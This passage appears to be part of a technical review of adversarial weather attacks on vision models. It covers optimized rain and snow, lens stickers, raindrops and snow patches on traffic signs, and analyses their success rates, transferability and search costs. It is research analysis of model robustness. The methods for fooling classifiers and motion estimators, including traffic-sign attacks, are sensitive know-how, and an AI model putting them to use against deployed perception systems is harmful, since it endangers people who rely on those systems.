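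At ε_n = 0.005, the optimized rain fooled Inception v3 on 98.6% of the images. Ordinary rain whose streaks covered the same area fooled it on 45.5%. The optimized rain must therefore have fooled it on at least 97% of the images that it classified correctly under ordinary rain.

Matching the area rules out the explanation that optimized rain does more harm because it covers more of the picture, but a difference in brightness could still explain the harm. Suppose 447 streaks each cover 20 pixels without overlapping, for a total of 8,940 pixels, or 10% of the image. If each covered pixel becomes brighter by 0.1, the average brightness of the image rises by 0.01. If each becomes brighter by 0.5, the average rises by 0.05, five times as much for the same area.

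Ordinary rendered rain probably differs in brightness from the attack's rain, because a renderer usually derives brightness from the scene. Columbia University's *Rain Rendering Pipeline* takes the photograph, a rough map of distances, the light sources, and the camera and rain settings, and draws streaks for each light source. The streaks come from a database by Kshitiz Garg and Shree Nayar, which *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* also uses. The database holds 20 streaks with 10 patterns of oscillation each, and the renderer stretches them to fit the path of each simulated drop. In such a system, a streak's brightness depends on the lighting, whereas in the attack it depends on the gradient, up to whatever limit the attacker has set.

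If the comparison rain comes from a renderer of this kind, its streaks differ from the optimized ones in shape and brightness profile, and they also have not been adjusted against the network. A cleaner control would use Zhai and colleagues' own generator with random seeds, shift and weights. Kaufmann and colleagues use this kind of control for their snow, although its brightness may still change during the optimization.

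In the density tests, the optimized rain had about a fifth as many streaks with 89 seeds as with 447. If the streaks were the same length in both tests, the sparser optimized rain also covered about a fifth of the area of the ordinary rain. Yet it succeeded on 81.5% of the images, against 45.5% for the ordinary rain. For the two to contain equal light, each optimized streak would have to be about five times as bright as an ordinary one. That is possible if the ordinary streaks are faint, but a small difference in brightness could not make up for the smaller area.

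The 45.5% is also high for unoptimized rain. In Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer experiment, unoptimized snow lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Part of the difference may come from the networks and the images, and Inception v3 may misclassify a few of the photographs even without rain. But ordinary rain at this density seems to cause many errors, so the comparison starts from a high baseline.

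### Results on a second classifier

Zhai and colleagues then tested the same rainy images on other classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. The optimized rain fooled Inception v4, an ordinary classifier related to Inception v3, on 54.3% of the images, while the ordinary rain fooled it on 43.2%. The gap between the two shrank from 53.1 percentage points to 11.1.

The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 images, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, assuming the rates are independent. The optimized rain therefore does more harm than ordinary rain, even to a network the attacker never used.

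As with Snow, the transfer result helps separate the effect of brightness from that of selection. The two classifiers have similar error rates on ordinary rain, 45.5% and 43.2%. If they are also about equally sensitive to brighter rain, greater brightness can explain roughly 11 of the 53 points on Inception v3. The other 42 must then come from fitting the streaks to that particular network. Selection may also explain some of the 11 points, if the networks share weaknesses.

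This estimate assumes that heavier rain affects the two networks alike, but the results for ordinary rain cover only one level of brightness. Inception v4 might be much more robust to very bright streaks. Even so, the transfer result makes it unlikely that brightness accounts for most of the white-box advantage.

Optimized attacks normally succeed less often when transferred to a different model. Guo and colleagues ran several attacks on the same competition images, also computing them on Inception v3 and testing them on Inception v4. The table compares their results with those for the two kinds of rain. The last column shows the success rate on Inception v4 divided by the rate on Inception v3.

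| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain, not optimized | 45.5% | 43.2% | 95% |
| Optimized rain | 98.6% | 54.3% | 55% |
| Optimized motion blur | 65.6% | 31.2% | 48% |
| Noise with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 97.8% | 47.1% | 48% |
| Noise computed on randomly altered copies (DIM) | 98.3% | 73.8% | 75% |

Optimized rain transfers slightly better than noise from MI-FGSM, an attack that steadies its steps with a running average of past gradients. It transfers much worse than noise from DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient so that the attack depends less on how one network responds to an exact arrangement of pixels. The rain attack ran for 20 iterations and the noise attacks for 10, so small differences between the rows mean little.

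Random alterations could probably help rain in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that their raindrop attack can be combined with DIM and similar methods, because these change how an attacker obtains the gradient, not what the gradient adjusts. The same reasoning applies to seeds, shifts and kernel weights. If the combination works, optimized rain could exceed the 54.3% on Inception v4.

An attacker who can test images on the target network can also keep drawing random weather until an image fools it. Liu and colleagues did this with generated raindrops and fooled Inception v4 on 53.9% of the competition images, almost the same rate as the transferred rain. Their drops were not purely random, because they had trained the generator to produce misleading ones, and drops on a lens look different from streaks. But the ordinary rain in Zhai and colleagues' comparison fooled Inception v4 on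 43.2% of images, 11 points below the transferred rain, and a few extra draws per photograph might close that gap.

Transfer can also depend on details that a real camera would not reproduce. Guo and colleagues repeated their blur attack in a driving simulator by moving a virtual camera along the computed path. They had to make all kernel weights equal, because nobody can choose them in a real exposure, and use one shift for the whole scene. The success rate fell from 97.6% for the digital version to 85.3% in the simulator on Inception v3, but from 87.8% to 9.7% on Inception v4. Adversarial rain uses the same kind of kernel weights, along with seed values that nobody can choose in real rain.

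## Snowflakes and streaks moved through a three-dimensional scene

The Snow attack and the rain attack by Zhai and colleagues scatter particles at random and don't move them afterward. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) and *Distracting Downpour* (2023), both by Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, let the attacker move the particles, which must also fall plausibly from one video frame to the next.

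### Optical flow and its error measure

Optical flow methods estimate an arrow from each pixel to where its content lies in the next frame. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of motion and depth estimation in bad conditions, defines the correct arrow as the true three-dimensional motion of the visible surface, projected onto the image. If a car moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 down, its pixels have the arrow (3, 4), which is 5 pixels long.

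The average endpoint error (AEE) compares two sets of arrows, f and g, over the N pixels of a frame:

AEE(f, g) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − gᵢ‖

In both papers, the attacker wants the network to predict zero flow, a scene in which nothing moves, but the papers use this measure differently to score the attack. The 2022 paper reports the distance between the attacked prediction and zero flow, which is the average length of the remaining arrows, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The 2023 paper reports the distance between a network's predictions with and without the weather, so a higher number means a stronger attack. Neither score measures error against the true motion. If a network predicts 12-pixel arrows on clean frames and 4-pixel arrows in the same directions on snowy ones, the attack scores 4 by the 2022 paper's method and 8 by the 2023 paper's.

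### The renderer, step by step

Most of the experiments use Sintel, a dataset made from a computer-animated film, because it includes the depth of every pixel and the movements of the camera, both of which the renderer needs.

The code that Schmalfuss and colleagues released first draws random points in a three-dimensional box and discards any that would be invisible in both frames. It gives each remaining point a small grey picture of a particle from a library, rotated by a random angle. It shrinks this picture with distance, sets its transparency according to depth, and blurs it with a disk-shaped filter to imitate an out-of-focus lens. For rain, it draws 20 copies of each particle along its path through the scene, so the streaks follow the perspective and the movement of the camera.

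The program then projects each particle into both frames:

q₁ = P(p + δ₁)

q₂ = P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

Here p is the particle's starting position in the scene, m is its fall between the frames, T accounts for camera movement, and P projects a point in the scene onto the image. The attacker optimizes the offsets δ₁ and δ₂, which start at zero. Changing δ₁ moves the particle in both frames without changing its fall, while changing δ₂ moves it only in the second frame.

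Next, the program hides particles that lie behind objects. It multiplies each particle's picture by a visibility

V = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − D)))

where d is the depth of the particle and D the depth of the scene at that pixel. Schmalfuss and colleagues use β = 250 for drawing and β = 30 for computing gradients. A flake 0.05 units behind a wall has a visibility of about 0.000004 with the first value and 0.18 with the second, so only the second gives a useful gradient. The released code leaves this differentiable depth check off by default, however, and the example commands turn it on only for fog. With the commands for snow and rain, the gradient therefore doesn't tell the attacker that a small move would bring a flake out from behind an object.

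Finally, the program combines the particles with the frame, by addition for white snow and rain and by blending for the grey flakes used in some tests. As in the single-particle formulas, θ sets a particle's opacity, although the papers call it transparency.

### How a gradient moves a soft flake

Consider a single row of pixels and a flake of brightness 1 whose profile is a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width 1. If its centre lies at u, the flake adds this much brightness to the pixel at x:

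B(x) = e^(−(x − u)²/2)

Moving the centre to the right changes that brightness at the rate

∂B(x)/∂u = (x − u) e^(−(x − u)²/2)

If the flake is at u = 0 and the gradient of the loss is 2 at pixel 1 and zero everywhere else, the derivative of the loss with respect to the flake's position is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21. The derivative is positive, so an attacker can raise the loss by moving the flake to the right. A move of 0.1 pixels raises it by about 0.12.

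The derivative shrinks to 0.88 when the flake's centre is halfway to pixel 1 and to zero when it gets there. It is also nearly zero when the flake is far from the sensitive pixel. If that pixel were at 5 instead of 1, the derivative at u = 0 would be only about 0.00004, and any small effect of a pixel near the flake would outweigh it.

Brightness and position complement each other here. At u = 0, the derivative with respect to brightness is also 1.21, but it grows to 2 as the flake reaches pixel 1. Once a flake is in the right place, the attacker can gain more only by brightening it.

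The real flakes are small pictures, not Gaussians, and their gradient also passes through the projection. With a focal length of F pixels, moving a flake sideways by s at depth d shifts it by Fs/d pixels in the image, so the same move shifts a nearby flake more than a distant one.

### The loss and the optimizer

Writing f̌ for the prediction on the attacked frames and n for the number of particles, the attacker minimizes

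AEE(f̌, 0) + Σₜ (αₜ/n) Σⱼ ‖δₜ,ⱼ‖² / dₜ,ⱼ, with t = 1, 2

The first term shortens the predicted arrows. The second penalizes long offsets, with both weights αₜ set to 1,000. The offsets have no hard limit like the ε of the classification attacks. Dividing by depth lets distant particles move farther, since their moves look smaller in the image, but it only partly compensates for the distance. A flake four times as far away needs an offset four times as long to shift by the same number of pixels, and its penalty is 16/4 = 4 times as large.

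Colour and transparency have no penalty, but they must stay between 0 and 1. To keep them in that range, the attacker converts each value ξ to η = atanh(2ξ − 1), which can be any real number, then adjusts η and converts it back. A pure white flake has a colour of exactly 1, which would make η infinite. This may be why the colour tests start with grey flakes.

The attacker takes 750 steps with Adam, an optimizer that scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the main attacks, Schmalfuss and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.00001. An Adam step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, so each coordinate of an offset can change by only about 0.0075 units in total. Snow falls 0.2 units between the frames, so a flake that falls 50 pixels can shift by only about 2 pixels in each direction.

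The optimized flakes probably stay so close to their starting points more because of this small range than because of the penalty. Even if every flake lay at a depth of 2 and used the full range in all three directions for both offsets, the penalty would add only about 0.17 to the loss, while the AEE is several pixels. The small shifts also help make the optimized snow look like ordinary snow, and the researchers found the two indistinguishable to a human observer.

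### From 1,000 to 5,000 flakes

The table combines results from both papers for three networks, of which SpyNet is the least accurate and GMA the most. All numbers are in pixels. For optimized snow, they are the average lengths of the remaining arrows, so lower means a stronger attack. For random snow, they are the changes from the clean prediction, so higher means more disturbance.

| Flakes | SpyNet, optimized | FlowNet2, optimized | GMA, optimized | SpyNet, random | FlowNet2, random | GMA, random |
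|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.04 | 6.33 | 8.56 | 3.55 | 3.94 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 | 5.44 | 4.33 | 6.38 | 5.33 | 7.58 | 2.51 |
| 3,000 | 4.54 | 3.19 | 4.42 | 6.75 | 11.95 | 4.14 |
| 4,000 | 4.14 | 2.38 | 3.38 | 7.75 | 17.01 | 5.91 |
| 5,000 | 3.62 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 8.67 | 23.42 | 7.91 |

Increasing the number of optimized flakes from 1,000 to 5,000 reduces the remaining motion from 7.3 to 2.7 pixels on average. But random snow also becomes more disruptive. For GMA, five times as many random flakes cause a change almost seven times as large, so the attack does not improve only because it has more flakes to move.

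The 2023 paper also compared random and optimized snow on the same frames, with 3,000 flakes each. Optimization increased the change in GMA's prediction from 4.14 to 9.85 pixels, and in FlowNet2's from 11.95 to 16.83. Across six networks, it multiplied the change by 1.4 to 2.4. For most of the networks, adding 2,000 random flakes instead of optimizing produced much of the same increase. For FlowNet2, it produced a larger increase, raising the change to 23.42 pixels.

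The choice of target partly explains FlowNet2's result. If the attack fully succeeds, the network predicts no motion, and the change is exactly the average length of the clean arrows. Random snow can cause a larger change because it can also make the arrows longer. In the 2022 tests, FlowNet2 predicted an average motion of 21.93 pixels under random snow, compared with 12 to 13 for the other two networks. Random snow had probably added motion to its prediction, and optimization then removed nearly all of it. The 2023 measure counts both as disturbance, so it understates how much the optimization changed.

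### Position, colour and transparency

The 2022 paper tested every combination of the two offsets and transparency with 3,000 flakes. The numbers are again the lengths of the remaining arrows, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| What the attacker optimizes | SpyNet | FlowNet2 | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random snow) | 13.29 | 21.93 | 12.25 |
| First offset, δ₁ | 5.26 | 4.51 | 5.76 |
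| Second offset, δ₂ | 6.53 | 4.72 | 6.88 |
| Transparency | 12.74 | 19.72 | 11.98 |
| Both offsets | 4.68 | 3.73 | 4.41 |
| First offset and transparency | 5.15 | 4.11 | 5.95 |
| Second offset and transparency | 6.21 | 4.84 | 6.89 |
| Both offsets and transparency | 4.54 | 3.19 | 4.42 |

The first offset matters most and transparency least. When the attacker changes only positions, the number of flakes and the brightness of each one stay the same, so the snow contains as much light as before, apart from small differences where flakes overlap or pass behind objects. Extra brightness therefore can't explain why GMA's remaining motion falls from 12.25 to 4.41 pixels, though it could still explain the results of the classification attacks.

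The first offset is also effective without making the flakes fall strangely, because it moves their whole path. It does have an advantage over the second offset, since it affects both frames.

The 2023 paper added colour and three more networks. GMA and the transformer FlowFormer build on RAFT's design. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) designed FlowNetCRobust in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* to resist attacks with small printed patches. The test used 3,000 grey flakes on 115 pairs of frames. The numbers now measure how much the prediction changes from the clean one, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

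| What the attacker optimizes | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random snow) | 10.23 | 10.68 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| First offset, δ₁ | 13.54 | 15.65 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 8.64 | 5.33 |
| Second offset, δ₂ | 11.99 | 14.21 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 6.69 | 4.04 |
| Colour | 12.86 | 15.95 | 7.52 | 6.00 | 7.58 | 4.74 |
| Transparency | 11.70 | 14.45 | 6.75 | 5.29 | 6.24 | 3.56 |
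| Both offsets | 14.08 | 15.87 | 7.71 | 8.27 | 9.42 | 5.49 |
| Colour and transparency | 14.06 | 16.71 | 8.94 | 7.39 | 8.99 | 5.84 |
| All four | 14.23 | 16.01 | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |

Transparency now has a clear effect, and colour alone works better than the first offset against FlowNetCRobust and SpyNet. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that some networks are more sensitive to the particles' position and others to their colour.

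The learning rates make this conclusion less certain. The runs that optimized only colour, transparency or both used a rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate of the other runs. In 750 steps at the higher rate, η can change by about 0.75, enough to raise a grey value from 0.5 to 0.82. At the lower rate, η can change by only about 0.0075, which raises the same value to 0.504. The run that optimized all four quantities used the lower rate, so it left colour and transparency almost unchanged.

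The results fit this explanation. Optimizing all four quantities beats optimizing the two offsets alone by at most 0.22 pixels. For three networks it does worse than optimizing only colour and transparency, although an attacker who controls all four could leave the positions unchanged. A stronger attack probably needs separate learning rates. The same problem could explain why transparency had so little effect in 2022, if those tests also used the lower rate. The 2022 paper does not state which learning rate they used.

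Changing a flake's colour is more effective than changing its transparency against every network, and the blending formula suggests why. A unit change in the colour γ changes a pixel by θB, while a unit change in the transparency θ changes it by B(γ − I), where I is the brightness of the background. Changing the transparency of a grey flake therefore has no effect over an equally grey background.

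Snow optimized for one network has much less effect on another. In the 2022 tests, GMA's remaining motion fell from 12.25 to 4.42 pixels with snow made for GMA, but only to 10.33 with snow made for SpyNet and 10.67 with snow made for FlowNet2. SpyNet's predictions did not move closer to zero with snow made for the other two. FlowNet2 was more susceptible, and its remaining motion fell from 21.93 to 16.54 and 14.21. Most of the advantage therefore depends on fitting the flakes' positions to a particular network, even though the shifts are tiny.

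### Snow compared with rain streaks

The 2023 paper models rain as blurred snow with a few other changes. Both have 3,000 white particles with the same transparency setting, which fall the same distance on average. The raindrops are smaller, vary slightly in speed and direction, and leave streaks 15% as long as the distance they fall between the frames. The table gives changes from the clean prediction. The results for random weather cover the full Sintel training set, while those for optimized weather cover only the 115 frame pairs, so comparing snow with rain is more reliable than comparing random with optimized weather.

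| Network | Random snow | Random rain | Optimized snow | Optimized rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 10.86 | 21.37 | 21.95 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 11.52 | 18.23 | 19.85 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 4.64 | 9.99 | 8.37 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 9.53 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 2.49 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 2.05 | 7.22 | 5.82 |

Snow disturbs the four lower networks in the table more than rain does, but optimization narrows the gap. For GMA, random rain causes 60% as much change as random snow, and optimized rain causes 75% as much as optimized snow. Blurred particles change each pixel less, but each streak touches more pixels that the attacker can use, so optimization may recover some of the lost effect.

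Whether snow or rain disturbs optical flow networks more depends heavily on how a program draws them. On KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes, random rain caused a change 44–65% as large as random snow did. Oei and colleagues later extended the renderer to longer sequences and pairs of cameras, and adjusted the snow and rain so that each reduced the similarity between clean and corrupted images by about the same amount. In their benchmark, rain disturbed all nine optical flow networks more than snow did. For GMA, one of the nine, rain caused a change of 33.0 pixels and snow caused a change of 5.3. Their rain altered about 90% of the pixels in an image, and their snow about 60%.

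Real footage shows no such gap. In *Adverse Weather Optical Flow* (2024), GMA had an average error of 3.75 pixels in real rain and 3.60 in real snow. The scenes differed, but these results don't suggest that either kind of weather is generally harder.

### What carries over to classification

The gradient-based method of moving particles applies unchanged to classifiers. Attacking a single photograph requires only the first projection and the first offset. The depth map helps give flakes realistic sizes and hide them behind objects, but an attacker could also move flat flakes across the image without one.

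The size of the effect may not carry over, because optical flow depends on matching two frames. A flake in a photograph can cover or alter something that a classifier uses. In a video, the flake also appears slightly lower in the next frame, and a network that matches the two correctly will detect downward motion. Even a particle that nobody has optimized therefore gives a false cue about the motion of the scene behind it.

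This probably helps to explain why random snow affects optical flow so much more than classification. Random snow hardly affected the classifiers in Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer experiment, but on the full Sintel training set it changed optical flow 42–71% as much as optimized snow did. The snow in the two experiments also differed in density and brightness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. The flow networks' usual training data also contained few such small, bright particles, and training RAFT with random snow made it much more robust.

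Some of the measured change in the predictions is correct. Where an opaque flake covers a wall, the visible surface is falling, so a perfectly accurate network would change its prediction there. To test how much this matters, Oei and colleagues left the altered pixels out of the score. The score changed by at most 5% for rain and 25% for snow. Because it is an average per pixel, the networks' predictions must have changed almost as much where the rain had not touched the image. The networks had spread the particles' motion into the background, which less accurate networks tend to do more.

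Optical flow networks were already known to have this weakness. In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Ranjan and colleagues altered a patch covering less than 1% of the image and disturbed the predicted motion far beyond it, in many cases erasing the motion of whole objects. Schrodi and colleagues traced the weakness to unfortunate design details combined with the aperture problem, which classifiers don't have to resolve. When only a small part of an edge is visible, a network can't determine whether the edge is also moving along its own length.

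Optimized snow must do more than spread its own motion, because the flakes keep falling while the networks predict almost no motion. The networks may be mistaking different flakes for the same one. If one flake lies at a pixel in the first frame and another lies there in the second, a network that matches them will predict no motion. With 3,000 flakes in a Sintel frame of 1,024 by 436 pixels, the nearest flake to any point is about 6 pixels away on average. Shifting flakes by 1 or 2 pixels could therefore line up some pairs, and denser snow would have more pairs close enough to line up. Neither paper tests this explanation.

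The snow in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), another benchmark, would make a useful comparison. Its two frames contain different flakes that share only their direction, so any match between flakes is false.

For a classifier, shifts of 1 or 2 pixels might achieve much less. A flake may have to move much farther to cover a dog's eye, and a soft flake gets almost no gradient at that distance. An attacker could start with wider flakes and sharpen them later, or try several random scatters and optimize each one. Schmalfuss and colleagues showed that moving particles can work very well, but they did not test their renderer on classifiers, so their results don't show how much moving particles would add to Snow or to Zhai and colleagues' rain.

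## Placement by fixed pattern or search: lens weather, snow on signs and raindrops

The gradient that moves snowflakes through a three-dimensional scene shows only whether a small move would help. An attacker can instead try whole placements, run the network on each and keep the most harmful one. This allows the attacker to compare spots at opposite ends of a picture, but each placement tested requires a run of the network. Some attackers avoid these runs by using a fixed pattern, while others test more than 100,000 combinations of position and colour.

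### Fixed patterns on small images

An attacker needs to know only the size of the images to use *fakeWeather*. The program makes one mask each for rain, snow and hail to imitate what sticks to a camera lens, and puts the same mask on every image. The mask turns the pixels under it nearly white for snow and hail and light grey for rain.

The snow mask has single-pixel flakes on every second row. Dense rows have a flake on every third pixel, and sparse rows have one on every sixth. The middle third of the image has only dense rows, while dense and sparse rows alternate above and below it. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, the published algorithm gives 11 dense rows of 11 flakes and 5 sparse rows of 6, for a total of 151 flakes covering 15% of the image.

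In the rain mask, five-pixel crosses cluster in the bottom corners, where drops tend to collect, and two-pixel patches and vertical lines are scattered elsewhere. The hail mask has irregularly placed clumps of eight pixels. The rain and hail algorithms can add or skip a shape at each position, so these masks have no fixed number of particles.

The tests used 200 CIFAR-10 images and three networks: LeNet-5, a small convolutional network; ResNet-32, a deeper one; and CapsNet, which groups neurons into "capsules" to track how features are arranged. The published success rates count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without added weather. The table converts these rates to accuracy.

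| Network | Clean images | Rain mask | Snow mask | Hail mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 74.9% | 28% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 33% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 64% | 70% | 37% |

The snow mask has similar success rates on LeNet-5 and ResNet-32, at 75.5% and 79.5%, but it lowers LeNet-5's accuracy by about 50 points and ResNet-32's by about 72. Snow lowers CapsNet's accuracy by only about 10 points, while hail lowers it by about 43. With 200 images, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small difference between snow and hail for ResNet-32 could be due to chance.

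A search can fool a network about as often as a fixed mask while changing far fewer pixels. *fakeWeather* compares its masks with an attack by Su and colleagues, which chooses the position and colour of a few pixels with an evolutionary algorithm. With three pixels, that attack fooled ResNet-32 on 79% of images, about the same rate as the snow mask with its 151 flakes. However, the attack needs many runs of the network for each image, while the mask needs none.

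### One patch of snow on a traffic sign

*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* describes snow that gradually builds up on a sign, but each of its test images has just one patch of snow. The attack targets LISA-CNN, a small network trained on photographs of US traffic signs. The tests combine five Google Street View photographs, one per type of sign, with nine pictures of snowballs from three image generators, giving 45 combinations.

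The program first finds the outline of the sign so that the snow stays on it. It sets the patch size in proportion to the available area, though the paper gives no figures. It then tries the patch at every feasible position, rotating some patches, and keeps the placement that produces the network's highest confidence in a wrong label. The attacker needs the network's confidence scores but not its gradients.

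A faster version runs a full search for the first snowball only. For the other eight, it searches a smaller area around the best spot found so far. The times in the table are ranges across the snowballs, and the last column leaves out the first snowball.

| Sign | Confidence in the correct label, clean image | Snowballs that worked | Confidence in the wrong label | Full search | Search of 25% of the area |
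|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85% | 9 of 9 | 33–82% | 93–96 min | 13 min |
| Yield | 68% | 7 of 9 | 26–55% | 16–19 min | 6–8 min |
| Pedestrian crossing | 87% | 9 of 9 | 82–94% | 56–62 min | 10–11 min |
| Merge | 77% | 9 of 9 | 96–97% | 12–13 min | 4 min |
| Turn right | 95% | 9 of 9 | 42–84% | 28–32 min | 3 min |

The search found no successful placement for two of the snowballs on the yield sign, even though the network had initially recognized that sign with the least confidence. The test used only one photograph per sign type, so it can't show whether yield signs are generally harder to attack.

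The look of the snow made little difference on the merge sign. With each of the nine snowballs, the network labeled the sign a pedestrian crossing, and it was more confident in that label than it had been in the correct one. The stop sign received four different wrong labels, most often a speed limit of 25.

For the stop sign, the nine full searches took 14.2 hours in total, and narrowing the area to 25% cut this to 3.1 hours. Narrowing it to 75% saved much less, and on the yield sign it made the search 3–17% slower. The narrowed search also tries several patch sizes, which may have used up the time saved. For the narrowed searches, the paper reports only run times, so it's unclear whether they found placements as harmful as those from the full searches.

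### Translucent dots on a camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, searched for patterns of dots to print on a transparent sticker over a camera lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus and appears as a large translucent spot. The program blends each dot into the photograph with an opacity that fades with distance from its centre:

α(ρ) = α₀ e^(−(ρ²/r²)^β)

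Here ρ is the distance from the centre, r the radius, α₀ the opacity at the centre and β the sharpness of the edge. With α₀ = 0.3 and β = 1, the opacity falls from 30% at the centre to 11% at distance r and about 0.5% at 2r.

An attacker could optimize all these numbers, but a printer and a real lens can produce only a narrow range of dots. Li and colleagues therefore printed 50 dots and photographed the same scene with and without each one. They fitted a single radius, opacity and edge sharpness to the photographs and kept these fixed. The attacker then chose only a position and one of ten colours for each dot.

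The search handles one dot at a time. It tests 45 by 45 positions, five pixels apart, in all ten colours, which makes 20,250 combinations, and keeps the best. It then does the same for the next dot while the others stay in place, and cycles through all the dots until the attack stops improving. It uses gradients only at the end, to fine-tune the positions.

This takes a lot of computation because the same dots must work on every image of a class. If an attacker tested each combination on 1,000 photographs of keyboards, one pass over six dots would take 121.5 million runs of the network.

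The goal is also harder than in most snow and rain attacks, because the dots must produce a particular wrong label. In digital tests with six dots, ResNet-50's accuracy on keyboard images fell from 85% to 48%, and the model labelled 36% of them as computer mice. For 50 other pairs of classes, average accuracy fell from 74% to 42%, and 31% of the images received the intended wrong label.

A single dot made the classifier label 27.9% of the keyboards as mice, and ten dots raised this to 49.6%. The first dot accounted for more than half of that effect, and each of the other nine added about 2.4 points on average.

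Fixing the radius and opacity makes the attack much less effective. When Li and colleagues used gradients to adjust both, and allowed any colour, the network labelled 83% of street signs as projectors. Six restricted dots produced the intended label for 33% of street signs, averaged over 50 target classes. The unrestricted dots were conspicuous and impossible to print. With printed stickers, the network gave the intended wrong label in about 52% of video frames.

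### Raindrops that blur the picture

A drop of water on a lens distorts the light passing through it but adds hardly any colour. *AdvRain* imitates this by blurring the photograph inside each drop and adding a fish-eye distortion. The drops have no opacity setting, but the width of the blur plays a similar role. The attacker fixes the blur width, the number of drops and their radius in advance, and the search chooses only their positions.

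The raindrop attack starts with Grad-CAM, a method for mapping which parts of a picture contributed most to a network's answer. The program tests N random candidates within those parts and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. It repeats this T times, for N × T tests in total, but the paper doesn't give N or T. The attacker needs access to the network because Grad-CAM uses its gradients, although the search itself doesn't. As with the camera stickers, one pattern has to work for a whole class of images.

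The table gives the accuracy of two networks on 224-by-224-pixel images that they classified correctly without drops. The covered area is an estimate that treats the drops as circles and ignores overlaps.

| Drops | Radius | Area covered | VGG-19, ImageNet | ResNet-34, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 pixels | 6% | 76% | 79% |
| 20 | 10 pixels | 13% | 59% | 69% |
| 10 | 15 pixels | 14% | 57% | 70% |
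| 40 | 10 pixels | 25% | 39% | 43% |
| 20 | 15 pixels | 28% | 37% | 55% |

VGG-19's accuracy depends closely on how much of the image the drops cover, and hardly at all on whether they are many and small or fewer and large. But forty small drops harm ResNet-34's accuracy more than twenty large ones do, although the small drops cover slightly less of the image. Some of the figures are imprecise, since another table in the paper gives 72% and 81% for ten small drops.

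The effect also varies between classes. Ten drops lowered VGG-19's accuracy to 43% on Walker hounds but only to 86% on parrots. ImageNet contains 120 breeds of dog, so losing a little detail can be enough to make a model confuse one breed with another.

*AdvRain* also compares its drops with the *fakeWeather* masks on larger images, at equal structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. The drops fooled the network on 65% of ImageNet images, and the fixed masks fooled it on 37%.

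### Raindrops from a generative network

Liu and colleagues trained a generative network to add raindrops to photographs, using 1,119 pairs of photographs with and without real drops. The network takes a clean photograph and 64 random numbers and returns the same scene with drops on it. None of the 64 numbers sets the position, radius or opacity of a particular drop, so changing one may move some drops, enlarge others and make others fainter.

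Training also uses a classifier's loss to make the generator produce misleading drops. The target for this loss is 2, which with the usual cross-entropy loss means that the correct class gets a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A higher target makes the drops more harmful but less realistic.

An attacker with access to the target network's gradients can use them to adjust the 64 numbers. Liu and colleagues did this from up to 25 random starts, with 10 steps each, and fooled six networks on 84–91% of the images from the NeurIPS competition. Redrawing the numbers at random up to 25 times, without gradients, fooled the networks on 48–63% of the images, depending on the network.

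Five draws fooled ResNet-50 on 51.2% of images. In a separate test, going from 25 to 35 draws raised the success rate from 63.4% to 67.1%. If every image had the same chance of fooling the model at each draw, the rate would have risen to about 75%, so some images seem to resist nearly all the generator's drops. With real drops sprayed on glass, five seconds of video contained at least one misleading frame for 92% of the competition images.

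### How the cost of search grows

An attacker can test every position for one snowball, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of particles grows. On a grid of 10 by 10 positions, k identical particles have C(100, k) possible placements. The table compares this exhaustive search with a greedy search, which adds one particle at a time and fixes each in the best free position before adding the next. The times are for an attacker who can test 1,000 images per second.

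| Particles | All placements | Time to test them all | Tests in a greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5 seconds | 199 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 2.7 minutes | 297 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 21 hours | 490 |
| 10 | about 17 trillion | about 550 years | 955 |

Greedy search can miss placements that only work well together. Suppose a drop over either eye of a dog raises the loss by 0.1, a drop over its nose raises it by 0.3, and drops over both eyes raise it by 1. The first drop goes to the nose. If the second goes to an eye, the total may be only 0.4. Placing the first drop again solves the problem here, because with one eye covered, its best position is now the other eye. The repeated passes in the camera sticker attack are useful for this reason, although they can still get stuck if an improvement requires moving two dots at once.

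Another option is to draw complete arrangements at random and keep the best, but this wastes many tests when there are many particles. Suppose there are 20 drops, and the harm each one does depends only on its own position and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Testing 100 spots for each drop takes 2,000 tests and gains about 2.5 per drop over an average placement, or 50 in total. Using the same 2,000 tests on complete arrangements gains only about 15, because good and bad spots largely cancel out within each arrangement. The description of *AdvRain* doesn't specify whether its candidates are single drops or complete arrangements, so its search efficiency is hard to judge.

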